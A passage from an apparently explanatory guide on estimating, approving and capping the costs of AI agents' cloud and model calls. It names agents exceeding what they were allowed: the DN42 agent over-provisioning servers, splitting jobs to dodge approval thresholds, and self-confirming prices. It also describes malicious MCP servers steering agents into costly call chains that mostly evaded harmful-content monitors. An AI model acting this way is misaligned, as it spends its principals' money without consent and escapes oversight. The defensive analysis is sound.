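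In a typical pair of sessions, keeping everything cost only about a hundredth of a cent more than using summaries, because the sessions were short and the models cheap. The percentage saved could be larger in a long session, where each result stays in the conversation for more calls. Summaries might work less well outside the experiment, since fixed rules may not pick out the important facts from messy text. The researchers also tested limits that stop a session before the next call, and the section on setting limits covers those limits.

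### Right answers that cost hundreds of times more

A malicious tool can also raise output costs by making the model write more. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered the text that MCP servers showed to the model, without changing the tools' names or the answers they gave. The altered servers led the agent through a series of long, unnecessary calls before giving it the real answer.

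The researchers tested six models: Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen-3 32B, Seed-32B, GLM-4.5-Air and a version of Llama trained with DeepSeek. They used 464 requests from two standard collections of tool-use tasks. In the most extreme result, Mistral Large generated an average of 57,255 tokens per request, about 658 times the 87 it generated when the server behaved normally.

The researchers describe this as an increase in cost per query, but they counted output tokens, not dollars. At Fable's output price, 57,255 tokens would cost $2.29 and 87 tokens about a third of a cent. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the largest ratio is partly due to a very small starting figure. Seed-32B wrote more under attack, about 85,000 tokens per request on one collection, but its ratio was only 65.5 because it normally wrote about 1,300.

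The agents usually still completed the task. On one of the collections, Llama 3.3 answered correctly in 96.2% of cases after the long series of calls, compared with 98.1% in ordinary use. A user who checked only the answer would usually have no reason to suspect the tool. Systems that looked for harmful content in the whole session flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, probably because the content was wasteful rather than harmful.

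The attack would also harm companies that run models on their own computers. It increased energy use by about 100 to 560 times and slowed other work on the same machines to roughly half its normal speed.

Zhou and colleagues tested the models in a simulator, on tasks that needed only one tool. The models are also old as of December 2026. The versions of Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and the others from 2025. Agents in real products may have limits that stop such a long series of calls, or they may use several tools and continue for longer.

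One experiment closer to everyday use found a much smaller effect. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Clawdrain project gave the agent OpenClaw a malicious add-on and ran it with a real, paid API. Token use rose by six to seven times, and by about nine times when the attack went wrong in a particularly expensive way. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for remote tools, because the attack used an add-on. They are still probably a better guide to a typical attack than 658 or 14,293, which are the highest results from large sets of tests.

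## Estimating the cost before approving

An approver can work out what a request will cost if it goes to plan and how much it could cost if it doesn't, but can't foresee a stolen key or a forgotten server. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the work is finding the quantities the request leaves out.

1. List every resource the call will create and every unit it will use, including those that come from templates and defaults.
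2. Look up the price of each one for the region and the account.
3. Write down the hours and the volume of use that the estimate assumes.
4. Add traffic, storage and support charges.
5. Work out an expected cost and a worst case.
6. Record what is still unknown, and how much it could change the total.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent wants to test how a website handles heavy traffic. It asks for an Auto Scaling group of m8g.8xlarge servers in Virginia. The group starts with two servers and can grow to ten. Each server has a 500-gigabyte disk and a public IP address, and they all share one load balancer. The agent expects the test to take two days.

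The servers are the largest item. Holori's *AWS m8g.8xlarge Price* lists them at $1.4362 an hour each in Virginia, as of June 2026. Prices can vary considerably by region. ec2db's *m7g.12xlarge*, a listing for a larger server of the previous generation, gives $1.6127 an hour in Mumbai and $2.5806 in Zurich, which is 60% more. The "starting price" at the top of that listing is the Mumbai one, so if an agent used it to estimate the cost in Zurich, the estimate would be more than a third too low.

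The account's discounts are harder to allow for. Holori also lists the m8g.8xlarge at $1.0551 an hour under a one-year savings plan and $0.7284 under a three-year plan, but a company with such a plan won't necessarily pay either price for new servers. If its existing servers already use up the whole commitment, AWS charges the full rate for new ones. If part of the commitment is unused, the new servers add nothing to the bill until they use up the rest. The approver can ask whoever manages the plan how much the request will add.

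A monthly estimate needs to state how many hours it assumes. For the same hourly price, ec2db shows both $1,161 and $1,178 a month, apparently because one figure assumes 720 hours and the other 730. That difference is harmless, but an estimate would be far off if it assumed two days of use and the resource ran for a month.

The table assumes the test will probably need two servers for 48 hours and send out 200 gigabytes. In the worst case, the group grows to ten servers at once, sends out 5,000 gigabytes and runs for 30 days because nobody notices until they read the monthly bill. Traffic costs $0.09 per gigabyte, AWS's usual starting rate for data sent to the internet, and the company's support plan adds 10% to its other charges.

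| Item | Likely cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $137.88 | $10,340.64 |
| Disks | $5.33 | $400.00 |
| Public addresses | $0.48 | $36.00 |
| Load balancer | $1.08 | $16.20 |
| Traffic | $18.00 | $450.00 |
| Support | $16.28 | $1,124.28 |
| Total | $179.05 | $12,367.12 |

The worst case is 69 times the likely cost. If it happens once in every twenty such tests, the expected cost, meaning the average over many tests, is:

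0.95 × $179.05 + 0.05 × $12,367.12 = $788.45

Most of that average comes from the one test in twenty that goes wrong, so a more accurate hourly price would improve the estimate very little. A 10% error in the price would change the likely cost by about $15. A scheduled job that deleted the group after three days would cut the servers' maximum cost from $10,341 to $1,034.

The table omits several things, including the fees for the load balancer's traffic and for the monitoring that Auto Scaling turns on, which are both probably small here. Spare commitment in a savings plan could reduce the cost of the servers to nothing. The biggest unknown is whether anyone will delete the group on time, which the approver can settle before allowing the request.

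### Price lists

AWS, Microsoft and Google publish their prices through APIs as well as on web pages. On AWS, a program can call `GetProducts` with a server type and a region to get the current price. An agent that does this avoids quoting an old price from its training data. Comparison sites such as Holori are easier for a person to read, but they may be out of date, so the approver should check when the site last updated the price.

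AWS lists several prices for one server type, depending on the operating system, whether other customers share the hardware, and what software AWS preinstalls. An agent can pick the wrong price and report an exact but incorrect figure. The public lists also leave out privately negotiated discounts, and they don't show how many servers a template will create or how long they will run.

### Estimates from an infrastructure plan

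Terraform is a program that builds cloud infrastructure from text files. Before it changes anything, it can produce a plan that lists every resource it would create, alter or delete. Infracost, an open-source tool, matches Terraform files or plans with a price list to estimate the monthly cost and how much it would change from the present one. HCP Terraform, the hosted version of Terraform, can show a similar estimate after producing the plan and before carrying it out.

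These tools handle the tedious work of opening the files, counting the resources and finding the prices, but they still have to assume future usage. Infracost can price a server from the plan alone, but it needs a usage figure from someone to price a storage bucket or an on-demand program. Without that figure, it reports that the cost depends on usage and adds nothing to the total. A plan made up entirely of such services could therefore show a total of $0 and still lead to a large bill.

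The approver should also check how the tool priced any group of servers. If it used the group's starting size, it would price the load test above as two servers running for a month. The test will likely be much shorter than that, but in the worst case it could use far more than two servers.

Cost-estimating tools can also miss duplicate resources. Terraform determines what to create by comparing its files with its record of what already exists. If an agent starts again in a new folder without that record, Terraform will plan a complete second set of resources, and the estimate will look exactly like the first. The estimates also leave out resources that an agent creates by running commands directly, so they would have missed the script that set up the oversized Cosmos DB databases.

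### Two meanings of "dry run"

A dry run is a trial in which nothing takes effect, but what it checks varies by provider. BigQuery's dry run is useful for estimating costs because it returns the number of bytes a query would process, and Google doesn't charge for it. For the 10-tebibyte events table in the earlier example, it would return about 11 trillion bytes, and the approver could calculate the $62.50 price from that.

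A dry run's estimate is only an upper limit for a clustered table, and it doesn't determine the price for an account with reserved capacity. The estimate also covers just one query, so the approver still has to ask how many queries the agent will run.

EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, has a `DryRun` option that only checks whether the caller has permission to make the request. If so, AWS returns an error named `DryRunOperation`, even though the check succeeded. The response contains no price, and it would be the same for one small server as for a hundred of the eight-GPU machines if the account had permission to launch both. When an agent says "the dry run passed", the approver should ask whether it estimated the cost or only checked permissions.

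### Counting tokens

Some language model providers offer a token-counting endpoint. The agent's software sends it the planned request, and the endpoint returns the number of input tokens, including instructions and tool definitions. It can't count the tokens the model will generate or the input of later calls. In the 50-call run described earlier, the endpoint would have reported 5,000 tokens for the first call, which cost 4 cents at Claude Fable's input price, but the input for the whole run cost $21.60 without caching.

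In *Token Budgets*, Khan compares three ways of estimating a call's cost in advance. The software reserves the estimated amount from a budget, makes the call, and returns whatever the call didn't use. A low estimate could let the agent overspend, so the default method overestimates. It starts with the size of the request in bytes, applies a safety margin, and adds the longest answer the request allows. For Anthropic's models, the margin is a factor of two, because complicated tool definitions had used up to 1.88 times as many tokens as the basic method predicted.

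| Method | Amount reserved, as a multiple of the actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Default, from the size in bytes | 6.20 on average, median 2.51 | None |
| Adaptive version | Median 2.11 | None |
| Exact token count | About 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

The default method's average is much higher than its median, so a minority of calls must have been overestimated far more than the rest. Khan says the estimate is usually four to six times the actual cost, and measured 5.64 times in a trial with Rig, a framework for building agents.

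With 1,000 sessions a day at an average of 50 cents, the default method ties up about $3,000 a day. This matters only to customers who pay in advance, because they must have that money available. Counting the tokens exactly avoids the problem but would add between 47 and 87 seconds over 50 calls. Few people would notice that delay in a long coding task, though many would in a conversation.

An approver can also narrow the estimate by asking the agent to set a lower limit on the length of its answer. With Claude Fable, the longest possible answer costs $5.12, while a limit of 2,000 tokens caps the output cost of each call at 8 cents.

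That calculation fails if the limit doesn't cover everything the provider charges for. Khan warns that some models, including OpenAI's o-series, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's extended thinking mode, write hidden reasoning that is billed but doesn't count towards the limit. First attempts to allow for this reasoning have been wrong by a factor of about ten. For such models, the approver should look for the provider's setting that controls the amount of reasoning.

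### Working the DN42 bill backwards

The agent that tried to scan DN42 asked for five m8g.12xlarge servers. CloudPrice, another comparison site, lists that type at $2.1542 an hour in Virginia. The figure is consistent with Holori's price for the m8g.8xlarge, since AWS gives the larger server one and a half times the processors and memory, and it costs one and a half times as much. For a full day, the five servers would cost:

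5 × $2.1542 × 24 hours = $258.50

AWS charged the operator $6,531.30, about 25 times as much. The choice of region can't explain the gap, because even if prices were 60% higher, as they are in Zurich compared with Mumbai, the servers would have cost only $414 a day.

InfoQ reports only the total, so any breakdown is inference. The table shows how much of each item alone would account for the $6,272.80 not explained by the five servers. It assumes that everything ran for 24 hours, the length of time the agent was active, according to Lan Tian. The figure for on-demand programs uses the price of the three-second thumbnail function in the study of denial-of-wallet attacks.

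| Possible cause | Quantity needed to explain the whole gap |
|---|---|
| More servers of the same type | About 121 |
| Load balancers, leaving out their traffic fees | About 11,600 |
| Runs of on-demand programs | About 226 million |
| Data sent to the internet | 70,000 to 80,000 gigabytes |

The agent reapplied its template repeatedly, so duplicate servers certainly added to the cost, but they probably don't explain all of it. If they did, 126 servers, including the original five, would have had to run all day, with about 6,000 processors between them. If the agent had added the duplicates steadily through the day, it would have needed roughly twice as many of them to reach the same cost. AWS limits how many processors an account can run at once in each region, and an individual customer's limit is usually far below 6,000.

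The load balancers cost far too little to matter unless they carried a great deal of traffic, so data transfer is the most likely source of a large extra charge. DN42's members connect through encrypted links across the ordinary internet, so a scan from AWS would send data out of Amazon's network, and AWS charges for that. At the agent's target speed of 20 gigabits per second, the servers would have sent 9,000 gigabytes an hour. Eight or nine hours at that speed would account for the whole gap.

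Nobody has shown that the scan ever ran that fast. A combination of charges is more plausible. For example, ten copies of the template running all day would have cost $2,585, and about five hours of traffic at the target speed would have accounted for the rest.

Outgoing data could have cost far more than the servers. AWS's rates for it fall in steps from $0.09 to $0.05 per gigabyte as the month's total grows. At those rates, a full day at 20 gigabits per second would cost about $14,700, or 57 times as much as the five servers. An approver could have priced the servers correctly and still approved the plan without noticing this charge. The agent mentioned the target speed when explaining the servers, so the approver could have asked for a traffic estimate.

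The operator also needed to ask how long the job would run. Their AWS key was due to expire the following week, but its expiry would not have deleted the five servers. The agent would have been unable to make calls, including the calls to remove the servers, and AWS would have kept charging for them beyond the $1,810 that seven days would have cost.

The scan might never have finished. According to a calculation in Lan Tian's post, sending one 64-byte message to each of the 2¹²⁰ internet addresses in fd00::/8 would take about 10²¹ years at 20 gigabits per second. The next heading in the post is "What I actually scan", which suggests that the agent intended to scan a smaller list. Nobody could have estimated how many hours the scan would take without that list.

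### Asking the agent for an estimate

An agent can save the approver a lot of time by looking up prices, counting the resources in a template and multiplying the two. Predicting how much work it will do itself is harder. In July 2026, TechRepublic's *AI Agent Cloud Costs Are Making Enterprise Budgets Harder to Predict* reported that frontier models couldn't accurately predict their own token use. It attributed the finding to Microsoft Research, but the study, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), is by Bai, Huang and colleagues, most of whom work at American universities.

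Researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, each of which involves fixing a real fault in an existing program. The agents attempted every problem four times. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the same agents for three forecasts per problem instead of a fix. Before making a forecast, an agent could read the code and run its tests, and it had one worked example to follow.

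Bai and colleagues calculated the correlation between forecast and actual use. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no such relationship. The best result was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of its output, so those forecasts accounted for only about 15% of the variation between problems. The best result for input was 0.38, from Kimi K2, although input was generally harder to predict than output.

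Correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors, so an agent that always predicted a tenth of the true figure would still score a perfect 1. An approver learns more from the direction of the errors, and all eight models tended to guess too low. They underestimated input tokens the most, with forecasts that stayed fairly small even when actual use ran into the millions. In the detailed analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated input was also the largest part of the bill, even at the discounted price for cached text.

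The worked example may have made the models look better at estimating than they are. Without it, most models didn't follow the instructions well enough to be tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did, but the correlations between their estimates and the actual values were only 0.12 to 0.21, and they underestimated by more than they had with the example.

Forecasting the cost of a task also costs money. GPT-5.2's forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost 32% as much. With two older Claude models, the forecast cost more than twice as much as the task. Asking for a forecast could therefore triple the bill, so the approver should limit how much the agent may read before giving one.

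Cost is hard to estimate partly because it varies between runs of the same task. When the same agent repeated the same problem, its most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The expensive runs were no more likely to succeed than runs of moderate cost, and in them the agent often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

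The approver's own sense of a task isn't a reliable guide to its cost either. Professional programmers rated how long each problem would take a person. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

### Newer models and better forecasts

The models in that study are now old. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and recorded 11,712 runs of 240 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's forecasts before starting were wrong by an average of 152,000 tokens, which would cost $1.22 at Claude Fable's price for uncached input. That error hardly matters for one task, but if the forecasts are nearly always too low, a thousand tasks could cost about $1,200 more than the agent predicted.

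The agents also gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true figure 90% of the time. On a group of tasks that were run repeatedly, the agents' own ranges contained it only 52.7% of the time, so an approver shouldn't treat the top of an agent's range as the worst case.

TokenCast is a separate program that learns from records of past runs. Before a task began, its estimates were little better than the agent's. Its average error in the same test was 144,000 tokens, and across all the tests it was slightly worse at this stage than the best competing method. Its ranges were more reliable, containing the true figure 82% of the time.

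TokenCast predicted token use much more accurately once the agent had started work. After each call, it used what had happened so far to predict how many more tokens the task would need. Its average error fell to 80,000 tokens, compared with 126,000 for the agent's own updated forecasts. Some of that improvement is automatic, because less of the task remains to predict. But TokenCast's lead over the best competing method also grew, to an average of 28% across all the tests.

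These studies measure tokens. An agent may be better at pricing servers, because it can look up most of the figures, but it can also choose far more servers than the job needs, as the DN42 agent did in its plan. The approver should ask for the list of resources, the prices and the assumed hours as well as the total, because a wrong assumption is easier to spot when it is listed.

### Estimating from a sample

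When a job consists of many similar calls, a small trial usually gives the best estimate. For example, if the agent processes 20 of 400 files, the approver can multiply the cost of that trial by 20 to estimate the cost of the full job. TechRepublic similarly recommends that companies base their budget forecasts on what each kind of work cost in its pilot stage. It cites a report by the research firm Forrester that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months.

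A trial shows the cost per item, but an estimate also needs the number of items. Amazon may have got both wrong in its failed author-matching project, which cost $1.8 million against a budget of about $187,500. Constantin notes that Anthropic's Haiku model costs a third as much as the Sonnet model Amazon used, and that AWS halves the price of work submitted in batches. If both savings had applied to the whole project, it would have cost about $300,000, still 60% over budget. Unless caching could have saved much more, Amazon probably underestimated the amount of work as well as choosing an expensive way to do it.

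Small trials also tend to miss rare, expensive items. Suppose most of the 400 files cost 15 cents each to process, but one in fifty is very long and costs $5. Even a random trial of 20 files has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of the long ones, in which case the estimated total would be $60 when the real total is about $99. Sorting all 400 files by size first would reveal the long ones at almost no cost, and the approver could then include a few in the trial and price them separately.

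## What an approval request should tell the approver

An estimate is only useful if the approver sees it before deciding. Besides the call itself, a request that could cost money should contain nine pieces of information:

1. What the call costs today. The provider may keep this money even if someone deletes the purchase an hour later.
2. The rate while the resource runs, per hour and per month. A charge of 50 cents an hour sounds small, but it comes to $360 a month.
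3. The expected total and the worst case. The load test in the previous section would probably cost $179 but could cost $12,367, and an approver who saw only one of those figures would misjudge it.
4. When the charges will stop, and who or what will stop them. "When the task is finished" isn't enough, because an agent that crashes never finishes.
5. Any renewal or commitment, with the last date for cancelling it.
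6. Which account pays. The account determines the discounts and limits, and the money may come from another department's budget.
7. What the agent has already spent on the task. Without this figure, the fortieth request looks just like the first.
8. The enforced limit, if there is one. An approver can accept a rough estimate more easily if something will block spending above $500. An email at $500 blocks nothing, so the request should call it an alert.
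9. Where the estimate came from, and what could change it most.

"None" is a good answer to some of these, but the agent should write it rather than leave a blank, because the approver can't tell from a blank whether there is no commitment or nobody checked for one.

The agent's software should fill in as much of the request as it can without relying on the model. It can look up the price, the paying account and the limit. The model has to supply its plan, such as how long it needs the server, and the software can multiply that time by the price.

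The spending so far is harder to report accurately. The provider's billing data may be a day old, so the software has to keep its own running total, including what any helper agents have spent. That total can also be wrong, so someone should compare it with the provider's bill from time to time. Khan's catalogue lists software that hides or misreports costs as one of its eight causes of trouble.

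### The same request, with and without its cost

Suppose an agent wants to rent a server to train a model. The bare request might look like this:

```
Launch a GPU instance for the training run
aws ec2 run-instances --instance-type p5.48xlarge --image-id ami-0123456789abcdef0
```

This is the AWS server with eight H100 GPUs priced earlier, but neither the number of GPUs nor the price appears in the command. The image, a template for the server's disk, attaches 1,000 gigabytes of storage that the command doesn't mention either. With the nine items filled in, the approver would also see this:

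| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Charge today | Nothing up front; hourly charges begin at launch |
| Rate | $55.16 an hour, or about $39,700 for 30 days |
| Expected total | $340 for 6 hours, including $9 for downloading 100 gigabytes of results |
| Worst case | $707 if it runs for 12 hours and sends out 500 gigabytes; $39,757 if the scheduled shutdown fails and nobody notices for 30 days |
| End of charges | The agent terminates the server after training; a scheduled job outside the agent terminates it after 12 hours |
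| Renewal or commitment | None |
| Paying account | The research team's account; no discount assumed |
| Already spent on this task | $31.20: $27.58 for a half-hour trial on the same type of server, and $3.62 for model calls |
| Enforced limit | None; an alert goes to the team at $500 |
| Source and main uncertainty | Holori's list price from April 2026; the training time comes from the half-hour trial and could be twice as long |

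The hourly rate is $55.04 for the server plus about 12 cents for the disk and a public address. The table leaves out tax and any support plan.

Whether the launch costs $707 or $39,757 depends on the scheduled job, so the approver should check that the job exists before allowing the launch. The April price may be out of date, but that matters less. If AWS had raised it by 20% since then, six hours would cost about $66 more.

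Most of the ten lines are short. For a 6-cent database query, the software could reduce them to one line with the maximum cost and the total spent so far.

### Whether MCP can carry a price

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard field or hint for a price. In March, MCP listed five open proposals for new hints, on matters such as trust, secrets and unsafe output, but none had cost in its title.

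Developers can currently publish a tool's price in `_meta`, a part of the tool definition that accepts custom fields. CTX Protocol's *Tool Metadata*, a guide for developers on one platform, includes pricing among the things they can declare there. But an ordinary client ignores fields it doesn't recognise, so only approvers whose software is built to read the price would see it.

A fixed price would also be of little use for a tool such as `call_aws`, which can list files or rent a GPU server. The price depends on the arguments. A proposal that could help is SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, which would add a step before the call:

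1. The client sends the tool's name and the intended arguments to the server.
2. The server returns a version of the tool's definition that fits those arguments.
3. The client uses that version to decide whether to ask for approval, and what to show.

The proposal's example is a file-management tool. The tool's general definition has to include a warning that it can destroy files, even though reading a file is harmless. With the extra step, the server could remove the warning for a read. The same exchange could return a price for a particular type of cloud server. SamMorrowDrums mentions cost estimates as a possible later use but puts them outside the current proposal. The proposal became a formal draft in February 2026, but the July version of the standard doesn't include it.

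Under the July version, a server can instead answer a call by asking for more information before completing it. In Model Context Protocol's example, a tool asks for the user's GitHub name. A cloud provider's tool could similarly reply, "This server costs $55.16 an hour. Continue?" The approver would already have allowed the call by then, so this question would be a second prompt, and it would appear only if the provider had taken care to include it.

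Besides a line of text, a provider could show the approver a small calculator that updates the total when they change the number of hours. It could do this with MCP Apps, an official extension to the Model Context Protocol that lets a server display an interactive page inside the agent's software (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

All these methods rely on the server for the price, and a malicious or careless server could send a false one. The standard already requires clients to distrust hints unless they have reason to trust the server. This is especially important for prices, because a falsely low one could lead someone to approve a call they would otherwise have refused. For well-known cloud services, the client can instead take the price from the provider's public price list. For an unfamiliar tool, it should at least tell the approver that the price came from the seller.

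### What current tools show before they provision

Some services already show the price before a purchase. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, has an MCP server with one tool that looks up the cost of a new project and another that records the user's confirmation. An agent can't create a project or a branch (a separate copy of a database for development) without that confirmation.

The confirmation is valid only for the price the user confirmed. A proposed addition to Supabase's instructions for agents describes a customer who upgrades to a paid plan between confirming the cost and creating the project. The server then rejects the confirmation because the cost has changed, and the agent has to look up the new price and ask the user again. Other approval steps could copy this rule. If the requested server's type, region or price changes after the approver has seen the request, the approval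 should no longer count.

The agent itself calls the confirmation tool, so it could look up the price, confirm it and create the project within a few seconds without asking the user. Developers who build a similar check should have the client collect the answer directly from the user.

AWS offers a plugin that helps Claude deploy applications. Anthropic's *Deploy on AWS* says the plugin includes a pricing server that gives the agent current prices. The plugin's instructions, reproduced in Open Skill Index's *Agent-plugins deploy*, tell the agent to analyse the code, recommend services, estimate the monthly cost, write the infrastructure template, and deploy, in that order.

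Because the estimate comes before the template, the user may have seen a figure that is too low if the template later adds a network gateway or a second zone. The estimate also depends on the model following its instructions, which tell it to show the monthly cost but also to deploy the application "with minimal user decisions". It would be safer to repeat the estimate from the finished template and require a separate approval for deployment.

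The plugin covers one kind of work. For AWS calls in general, AWS says its Agent Toolkit, a package that includes its MCP server, lets companies restrict what agents may do, apply different permissions to calls that come through MCP, and log every call. These controls can block an agent from renting GPU servers at all, but AWS's description of them doesn't include showing a price before a call.

One of Google Cloud's tools opens a billing subaccount, which is an account for charges under an existing one. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, the request contains the new account's details and the name of its parent. An approver would have to look elsewhere to learn who will pay the charges the agent adds to it.

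### Payment protocols that send the price first

Payment protocols start from the price because the seller needs to know how much to collect. One of them, x402, is named after 402 Payment Required, a status code that websites have rarely used. The agent's software requests something, such as a page of data, and the seller's server replies with the code, the price and where to send the money. The software then repeats the request with a signed payment attached.

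With x402, the software receives the price before it pays, so it can compare the price with a limit or show it to someone, but it doesn't have to do either. PixelMind AI describes x402 as a way for software to pay instantly without human involvement, and reports that Coinbase, Cloudflare and Stripe were forming a nonprofit to govern it.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in 2025, focuses more on proving what a person agreed to. If the buyer is present, they sign a record of the exact items and the total price. If the agent will buy later on its own, the buyer signs instructions in advance, which can include a maximum price. Either way, if a seller charges more than the buyer agreed to, there is evidence of the mismatch. This is similar to Supabase's confirmation, except that the person signs instead of the agent making a tool call.

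These protocols work best for purchases with a known total, which a cloud server doesn't have at launch. A provider could get around this by selling the server one hour at a time, with a new payment for each hour. The eight-GPU server would still cost $55.04 an hour, but if the agent crashed, the payments would stop and so would the server. However, a failed payment could also shut down a training run that was nearly complete.

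Stripe Projects, built by the payments company Stripe, is closer to how cloud services are usually sold. An agent can use it to open an account with a provider, start a paid subscription and buy a domain (Cloudflare, 2026). The agent chooses from a catalogue, and Stripe gives the provider a payment token so that the agent never sees the customer's card number. Render, one of the providers, describes a request that updates prices and plans every ten minutes. The catalogue can list flat fees, usage charges and combinations of the two.

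The agent therefore has access to a current price, but a person may not see it. The user only has to accept Cloudflare's terms and link a payment method. Stripe relies mainly on a spending limit, which is $100 a month per provider by default.

Stripe also supplies the amount spent so far, which is the hardest item to obtain elsewhere. Banna's *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* describes a single view of each project's costs across all its providers. An approval request could take that figure directly from Stripe, although it wouldn't include anything the agent bought outside the system.

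### What ticket buyers did when they saw the full price

The best evidence that the timing of a price affects decisions comes from a 2015 experiment by StubHub, a ticket resale website. StubHub had been showing prices with all fees included from the start of the purchase. In the experiment, some users saw the full price immediately and others saw the fees only later in the purchase. The fees were generally at least 15% of the ticket price.

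In *Price Salience and Product Choice*, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the results for several million users. People who didn't see the fees at first spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to complete a purchase, according to a summary of the study. Showing the full price from the start therefore cut spending by about 17%.

Some of that reduction came from people buying nothing, and some from people buying cheaper tickets. Cheaper tickets accounted for at least 28% of the fall in revenue, or about 5 of the 17 percentage points. Showing fees late also made prices harder to compare, according to records of what users clicked on.

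In an earlier version of the paper, Blake and colleagues found that the effect continued after a user's first purchase and applied to experienced users too, so experience may not teach buyers to expect the fees. This makes it less likely that an engineer who approves cloud requests every day will remember to allow for the missing costs.

Unlike ticket buyers, who spend their own money on something they want, approvers usually spend an employer's money on something an agent has requested. They also typically see one proposal, which they can only accept or refuse, whereas ticket buyers can compare hundreds of tickets. These differences could weaken the effect of a price, since an approver may not care much about $50 of company money.

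Another difference could make the effect stronger for approvers, who may see no price at all before the charges begin. Everyone on StubHub saw the full price before paying, and the experiment varied only how early they saw the fee. Learning that a server costs $55 an hour is a much bigger change than seeing a 15% fee a few pages earlier.

Companies therefore shouldn't use the 21% figure to forecast their savings. But the study suggests that an approval request should make comparison easy. If the GPU request also gave the price of the next smaller server that could do the job, the approver could ask for that one instead of having to either approve the $340 or reject the request.

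No published experiment seems to have tested whether engineers shrink or cancel cloud requests when they see a cost estimate, or whether people refuse more of an agent's purchases when they see the price. A company with many requests could test this by showing the price on a random half of those below some safe amount. It could then compare how many requests people refused or changed in each half, and what the approved ones eventually cost.

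### Approving each call or approving a budget

An approver can judge a single purchase well if the request is complete. But an agent may make hundreds of calls in a day, so someone has to decide which ones a person should review.

If the agent asks before every call, the approver can stop a bad purchase before it happens. A budget limits how much the agent spends but not what it buys. With a $300 budget, the DN42 agent could still have rented its five oversized servers for a day, at about $258. Someone who read the template first could have objected.

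The main reason to approve a budget is that people care about the total cost, which no single call shows. Approving Amazon's author matches one at a time would not have revealed that the project would cost $1.8 million. A budget also lets the agent work while the approver is asleep or at lunch, and avoids long waits for approval, during which a language model's cached text can expire.

People also stop reading requests when an agent asks about everything. If an agent sends 200 requests a day and the approver spends 30 seconds on each, that takes an hour and forty minutes, mostly on calls that cost a few cents. Few people will keep it up, and a request for an expensive server may then get the same quick click as the others. SamMorrowDrums makes a similar complaint about needless warnings on harmless file operations. Model Context Protocol reports that developers of autonomous agents tend to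 treat confirmations as a hindrance and rely instead on sandboxing, which restricts what the agent can reach.

When Stripe launched its payment wallet for agents in April 2026, a person had to approve every transaction, with budgets planned for later, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Stripe — Giving agents the ability to pay* (2026). Stripe Projects already has budgets, but its default limit of $100 a month applies to each provider separately. There are 49 providers, according to Banna, so an agent that used all of them could spend $4,900 a month without exceeding any limit. An approver who wants to allow $100 for a whole task needs one limit on total spending across all providers.

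A fixed budget can also end useful work too early. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 tasks with a limit of 10 cents each, and it completed 13. When the software released more money as the work progressed, the agent completed 22. Ten cents is very little, and a larger fixed budget would presumably have helped too. But the result supports giving an agent a modest sum at first and asking for a progress report before adding more, especially when nobody can predict how long a task will take.

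The two approaches work well together. The approver sets a budget for the task, and the software asks about a call only if its worst-case cost is above a threshold, it involves a renewal or commitment, or the software can't work out its price.

Suppose the budget is $50 and the threshold is $10. A resource with no deletion date has no limit on its total cost, so the software immediately counts 30 days of its charges against the budget. The table applies these rules to calls discussed so far.

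| Proposed call | Cost | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Query on the 10-gibibyte table | 6 cents | Allow, and deduct 6 cents |
| Public address with no deletion date | $3.60 for 30 days | Allow, and deduct $3.60 |
| Query on the 10-tebibyte table | $62.50 | Ask, because it is above $10 |
| Eight-GPU server for training | $340 expected | Ask, because it is above $10 |
| Automatic renewal for a domain | Nothing today | Ask, because it renews |
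| Shield Advanced subscription | $36,000 | Ask, because it is a commitment |

The approver would see only the four of these six calls that matter. The threshold has to apply to the worst-case cost, because a server expected to cost $9 could still run for a month. The software also has to deduct the cost of calls below the threshold from the budget, or an agent could avoid asking for approval by splitting a large job into small ones. For example, it could split the $62.50 query into ten queries of $6.25, each below the $10 threshold. After the two deductions in the table, the budget would cover seven of them, and the agent would have to ask before running the eighth.

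## Setting limits that hold when the estimate is wrong

A task budget works only if software blocks any call that would exceed it. Some charges also fall outside the budget, for example when a server keeps running after its task ends or a thief uses the agent's key. Teams therefore also need limits outside the approval step, which differ in what they block and how soon they take effect.

### How far spending goes past a limit

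Overshoot is the money spent beyond a limit before the limit takes effect. To estimate it, multiply two numbers:

overshoot = spending rate × delay

Much of the delay is billing lag, the time usage takes to appear in the data that alerts and caps rely on. Alerts add the time until someone reads them and acts.

The thief who ran up $82,314 on a Gemini account in about 48 hours spent roughly $1,715 an hour. The table compares that rate with the $55.04 an hour AWS charges for the server with eight H100 GPUs.

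| Delay before spending stops | Gemini theft | Eight-GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $286 | $9 |
| 1 hour | $1,715 | $55 |
| 12 hours | $20,579 | $660 |
| 24 hours | $41,157 | $1,321 |

With a $300 cap and a ten-minute delay, the theft would have cost the company about $586.

That figure assumes the thief spent at a steady rate, but a delay could cost more during a burst. If half of the $82,314 was spent in the busiest three hours, the thief was spending about $13,700 an hour, and a ten-minute delay during that time would have cost nearly $2,300. Isuru Fonseka's $17,000 in charges built up within minutes, so a cap with that delay might have let most of them through.

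A team can reduce overshoot by shortening the delay or lowering the account's maximum spending rate. It can also set the limit below what it can afford, to leave room for the overshoot.

| Control | What it stops | How soon | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
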